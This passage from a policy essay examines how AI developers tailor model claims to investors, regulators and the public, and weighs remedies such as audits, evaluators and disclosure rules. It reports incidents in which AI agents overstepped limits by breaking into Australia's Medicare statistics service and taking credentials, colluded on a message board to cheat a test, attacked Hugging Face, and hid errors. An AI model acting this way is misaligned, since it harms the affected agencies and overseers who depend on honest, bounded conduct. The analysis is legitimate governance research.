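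Researchers need to score certainty separately from the estimates themselves, because a company can give two audiences similar estimates with different confidence, as Anthropic did with METR and the public in August 2026. Stelling and colleagues faced a similar problem in scoring safety frameworks, and gave "we may consider" fewer points than "we will".

Coders who knew a claim's audience might see what they expected to see, so an editor should remove company names, greetings and standard legal phrases before the coders read each claim. The coders should also guess each claim's audience. If the four possible audiences were equally common, they would be right about 25% of the time by chance. A much higher rate would mean they could still recognise the type of document.

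A language model could code thousands of claims, but people would have to correct its results. Karasan's model classified 11.6% of passages as describing AI in use, but human annotations of 1,000 passages showed that it had missed almost half of the real cases. The corrected figure was 16.5%. If a model missed more strong claims in prospectuses than in system cards, its errors would look like a company's strategy of claiming less to investors. The reviewers should check a random sample from every type of document, because running the model again wouldn't reveal these errors, as the EU study showed. At least two people should also code each checked passage independently, which Karasan didn't arrange.

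### Separating strategy from convention

Even a carefully measured difference in how companies describe their models might come from the conventions of each type of document, so researchers would need a baseline from another industry. Drug companies are a good choice because they describe the same drug to shareholders and to regulators.

Suppose AI companies' claims average 2.8 to investors and 1.9 to regulators, a gap of 0.9. On an equivalent scale, drug companies' claims average 2.5 and 2.1, a gap of 0.4. Convention could then explain 0.4 of the AI companies' gap, leaving 0.5 unexplained. With 60 matched comparisons in each industry, and gaps that typically vary by about one point, the margin of error on that 0.5 would be about 0.36. It would be wider in practice because comparisons from the same company tend to resemble each other.

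Drug companies may also tailor their claims to their audience. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* cites earlier research that found companies often played down climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators made them report more. If the drug-company baseline already includes some strategic tailoring, subtracting it will understate how much AI companies do the same.

The researchers should also compare documents of the same type from times when a company had more or less at stake. A company's letters to lawmakers follow much the same conventions before and after someone introduces a bill that would bind it. If its claims about an existing model become weaker after the bill appears, with no new test results, convention is a poor explanation for the change. Earnings calls before and after a large share sale would allow a similar test of whether claims are stronger when a company has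 shares to sell.

To measure omissions, the researchers would instead check, for every result in a system card, whether the company also gave it to investors. A company that leaves out test results because investors seldom ask for them should omit good and bad ones at similar rates. If 40% of the good results reached investors but only 5% of the bad ones did, that would suggest the company was favoring good results.

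Strategic shifting would be the best explanation if the gap between what companies tell different audiences were clearly larger than in other industries, changed with money or legislation while the evidence about the models stayed the same, and came with selective omissions. Any one of these alone would be weaker evidence. A few flat contradictions would not be enough, because a careless department could cause them.

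The evidence would count against strategic shifting if the gap between audiences fell to the baseline when researchers compared claims about the same model, with the same safeguards, on the same date, and if companies revised their claims to every audience at about the same time after new tests. A company that exaggerated equally to everyone could still pass, and researchers would have to compare its claims with tests run by outsiders to detect that.

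## What differing claims do to risk regulation

Nobody has measured how often AI companies tailor their claims to an audience, but governments already act on those claims. Under the California and New York laws, no official approves a model before its release. The developer tests the model, decides whether it has reached a capability threshold, chooses the safeguards and releases it. Officials learn about these decisions from the developer's own report. A misleading description can therefore affect a release before anyone in government has read it.

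### From a test to a decision

| Step | How the description can vary | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company chooses the model version, the tools and the number of attempts | Outside testers who have the same model |
| Judging the threshold | The company chooses the cut-offs and which tests count | Readers of the system card, if the company publishes the cut-offs |
| Reporting | The company gives one reader the full result and another a redacted one | Anyone who receives both versions |
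| Safeguards and release | The company describes the filtered product to officials and the unfiltered model to investors | Testers who can switch the filters off |
| The government's response | Officials act on whichever claim reached them | Officials who also read the company's other documents |

Very few people can check more than one or two of these steps. METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's August estimate of its research speed only because Anthropic gave it the private version. State offices receive the company's own summary but not the model. Customers can use the model, but only with its filters on. Some employees can see everything, but most of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

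Company claims also influence the law before any of these steps, because lawmakers rely partly on what companies have told them about future models when deciding which dangers a law should cover. If poor testimony leads a legislature to leave out a danger, companies don't have to report that danger even if their tests find it.

### What a weak test does to an honest report

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A sound test catches 90% of dangerous models and correctly clears 95% of safe ones. With weak elicitation, the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, though it still clears 95% of safe ones. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

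| | Sound test | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reported "below threshold" (of 300) | 30 | 150 |
| Safe models reported "below threshold" (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a model reported "below threshold" is dangerous | 30 / 695, about 4% | 150 / 815, about 18% |

In both cases, the company truthfully reports that the test result was "below threshold", but the remaining danger is more than four times as high after the weak test.

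An official who can't tell which of the two tests the company used, and thinks them equally likely, should estimate the remaining danger at about 12%. If the government demands extra safeguards whenever the estimate is above 10%, it will demand them from both careful and careless companies. Careful companies then gain nothing from the money they spend on better testing.

Suppose a company uses the sound test but exaggerates the results, perhaps to impress lawmakers. It reports 30% of its safe models as dangerous, although the test flagged only 5% of them. Officials receive 480 warnings, 210 of them false, whereas an honest company would have sent 305, 35 of them false. If officials act on every warning, they restrict 210 safe models, and people lose any benefits those models would have brought to medicine or computer security.

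Officials might instead learn to distrust the company and act on only half of its warnings, chosen roughly at random. They would then leave 135 of the 270 correctly flagged dangerous models unrestricted, in addition to the 30 that the test missed. The total of 165 is slightly more than the 150 that weak elicitation lets through, so exaggeration can eventually do as much damage as understatement.

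Real cases of either kind are hard to classify. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been sensible, but an official who remembers the episode has some reason to discount later warnings. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have been a needless restriction that Anthropic's warnings helped cause, but outsiders can't tell without the government's full reasons.

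### The Medicare breach

In the summer of 2026, Australia depended on OpenAI, an American company, to tell it about a break-in on Australian systems. An experimental OpenAI model without the usual safeguards was working on a training task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figures, it got into the statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance system, on June 18, US time, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI's statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), says that the model did not access individual patients' records.

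OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, about 55 of them before OpenAI had recorded the breach and 29 after. In late August, before it sent that email, OpenAI published a technical report on a different incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

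OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. That is reasonable, but the email had an important error or gap. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Eighteen days later, OpenAI publicly disclosed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have discovered this in between, but an agency relying on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords immediately.

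The government was slow too. Staff first read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI's models had also accessed three other agencies' websites. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on September 10, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24.

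*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon also called the breaches "not super sophisticated", while OpenAI's public statement described "a new kind of cyber incident". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can use a simple technique without anyone having asked it to. But Kwon's description gives the agency a reason to fix its website, while the public statement gives parliament a reason to pass a law.

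At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". But Anthropic was waiting to finish its reviews before it told US officials about its own models' incidents, much as OpenAI had done in Australia. This doesn't make Orr's statement false, because he was describing what Anthropic would do, but it is a good reason to prefer a legal deadline to a company's promise.

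A government review of the breach, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also said developers have the best view of what their models can do, and advised the government to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In November, the government decided to require companies to report AI breaches and to set up a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plan includes "significant penalties".

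A 72-hour limit like the one in New York's law would have required OpenAI to report by about August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. But no reporting deadline could have shortened the 55 days before the company noticed the break-in. Better monitoring might have, either at OpenAI or at Services Australia, which also failed to detect it.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California and New York wrote their laws around catastrophic harm, so a stolen table of medical spending probably falls outside them. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar gap in Europe, where the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for the kind of incident its models caused on a German wiki. OpenAI has since adopted its own reporting framework, which it can change whenever it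 likes. When it adopted the framework, it disclosed six more cases, including some in which models hid errors or misused credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

### Comparing and merging documents

The cheapest remedy is for officials to compare what a company has already published. A few trained staff could check each prospectus and launch announcement against the system card for the same model. They would catch omissions, such as OpenAI's failure to say how close its "research intern" came to the company's threshold for automated research. They would catch weak elicitation only if the company had reported a better result elsewhere, as Google did when it recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. If every document relied on the same weak test, the staff would find nothing wrong and the remaining danger would still be 18%.

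It isn't obvious who should compare what a company tells different audiences. SEC staff read prospectuses but have little reason to know about virology tests. The New York office will know about catastrophic risk, but it has no duty to read what a company tells shareholders. Most of the differences a reviewer found would also be innocent, caused by different dates, model versions or safeguards, and companies would have to spend time explaining each one.

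A stricter remedy would require companies to make the same claims to all audiences. For each model, a company would keep a public list of its capability claims, giving the model version, the test conditions and whether safeguards were on. Every document could explain or select from these claims but not contradict them. This would prevent most accidental contradictions, and reporters could no longer confuse code Claude wrote with research it led.

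Keeping the list would take fairly little work, since companies already record most of this information. But economists who study speakers with two audiences have shown that a company that must tell everyone the same thing sometimes tells nobody anything useful. A company could also satisfy the rule by repeating the same weak result to every audience.

### New disclosures for investors and the public

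Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want securities law to play a larger role in governing AI. Their proposals follow the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, which require a listed company to report a material attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. They propose guidance on which AI events count as material, a similar item for AI incidents on Form 8-K (the form for urgent news between regular reports), and a permanent AI section in the annual report. They also want more enforcement against AI washing.

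Strauss and colleagues' last proposal, which may be the most important for the largest developers, is to reverse a 2012 change in the law. That year, Congress let companies have up to 2,000 shareholders of record before they must report publicly, up from 500, provided that most are wealthy or institutional investors. Reversing the change might force a company such as OpenAI to publish regular reports even if it never listed its shares.

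Companies now report most AI events under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests that they don't know where such events belong or when they become material, according to WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*. An incident item would replace this arrangement. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee was due to discuss a more basic reform, asking companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" (Radical Compliance's *Call for More Corporate Disclosure on AI*). Definitions would make it easier to compare documents.

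The drawback is that materiality depends on what matters to investors. The Medicare breach did little direct damage and might not have moved a share price, so a listed company could have decided not to report it. Strauss and O'Reilly, who co-wrote the paper, also argue in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025) that corporate filings should cover one of two stories about AI risk and leave out the other, runaway superintelligence. The paper's remedy therefore targets business risks and would give regulators little information about biological weapons or automated research.

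The SEC is also unlikely to add a disclosure section on AI soon, because it is cutting disclosure in general. In May 2026 it proposed to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, to exempt more of them from the full disclosure rules and to cancel its rules on climate risk, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

Chakravorti's second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement", would cover harm to everyone except investors. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, and he suggests checking Anthropic's prospectus against it. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of human skills through disuse. A Public Risk Statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

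Anthropic could produce such a statement at modest cost, because Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. But nobody would clearly be responsible for checking it. Shareholders can sue under Section 11 over errors in a prospectus, while a Kenyan content moderator or a patient in Warsaw would have no similar right to challenge errors in Anthropic's statement.

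### Auditors and evaluators

Documents alone can't show whether a test caught 90% or 50% of dangerous models. To find out, someone outside the company has to examine the test or run another one.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests it described, dropped any tests, and applied its own cut-offs. The auditor could also compare the full results with what the company told the public.

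Annual audits are slow for this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an auditor who started work in December would find that the company had already replaced at least one model. Audits also depend on the standard the auditor applies. Stelling and colleagues gave most safety frameworks low scores, so a company could follow its own framework faithfully and still test its models badly. An auditor who wants next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient with whoever pays for the audit.

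Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei has proposed, could respond much faster. They could see weak elicitation as it happened, ask for more attempts and read a result before the communications staff did.

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what outsiders add. OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on it in late August. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", whereas the outside team's report included it. A reader needs that reasoning to judge whether the agents stumbled into the attack or planned it.

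The outside team found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board to cheat on a test and that around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to notice, the first in late May, when an internal team saw one agent using a message board. Jackson and Ford (2026), who report these details in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than its results. The outside team also arrived after the attack. A permanent evaluator might have heard about the message board in May, though OpenAI's own staff did and failed to see its importance.

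Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, and few people have the skills to evaluate models. The larger difficulty is that if a company can redact an evaluator's findings, as Anthropic did with METR's, the evaluator can't always tell the public what it learned. A law could let evaluators send unredacted findings to a regulator, so that a company could protect its secrets from competitors without keeping them from the government.

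### Whistleblowers and government tests

Employees may notice when their company's lobbyists tell a senator one thing and its salespeople tell a fund manager another, which auditors and evaluators are unlikely to see. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A salesperson who spotted a false claim in a pitch deck would have to rely on securities law instead. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and its programme also covers fraud by private companies.

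Whistleblower protection costs the public very little, and it works even when a company hides a result from everyone but its employees. But it is unreliable, because nobody can count on an employee coming forward and most employees see only part of the evidence. A researcher who considers a test too weak may just have lost a fair argument with colleagues.

Government testing gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the company. In the worked example, suppose a company with weak elicitation reports a model as "below threshold", leaving an 18% chance that the model is dangerous. If the model also passes a sound government test whose errors are independent of the company's, that chance falls to about 2%. However, the government's test would wrongly flag about 33 of the 665 safe models that the company had cleared.

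The benefit depends on the government's test being independent of the company's. If the government copied the company's test and set-up, it would miss the same dangerous models, and the chance would stay near 18%. Testers therefore need their own tests, a version of the model without its filters, and more time than the UK's AI Security Institute had with Fable 5. They also need to be able to publish their findings.

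Governments also have their own interests. The Pentagon is a customer for AI, and some officials want their country to win the AI race. Companies fear that a government able to test models will also ban them without explaining why, and the June order against Anthropic shows this fear is reasonable. Requiring testers to publish their reasons, with dangerous details removed, would partly address it.

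### Would companies go quiet?

A company can avoid any penalty for inconsistency by making all its statements accurate or by making fewer of them. Making fewer is easier, and lawyers already worry about candour. Anthropic warns investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti.

The penalty would fall hardest on the most open companies. A company that publishes five documents about a model creates 10 pairs in which a critic could find a mismatch, while one that publishes 20 creates 190. Because any mismatch could lead to a lawsuit, a company might drop its risk reports, its corrections and the awkward footnotes in its essays.

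A strict rule would also discourage early warnings. OpenAI's email to Services Australia and its later public statement differ on whether the model took credentials. A lawyer could call that difference an inconsistency, and the next company's lawyers would advise it to wait until it knew everything, which is the kind of delay Australia complained about. A sensible rule would exempt preliminary reports if the company labels them as such and corrects them promptly. California and New York already exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, although no court has decided what that means for a preliminary report.

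Companies' silence is a problem mainly where disclosure is voluntary. Regulators could reduce it by requiring companies to report a few facts about every frontier model: the version tested, whether the safeguards were on, the number of attempts, how the testers counted refusals, and the cut-off for each test. Officials could then start to tell sound tests from weak ones, and executives could still speak freely about the future without much legal risk.

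But a company could comply with such a list and still skip the tests most likely to produce unfavorable results. Evaluators inside the lab or government testers could run those tests if the law gave them access to the model.
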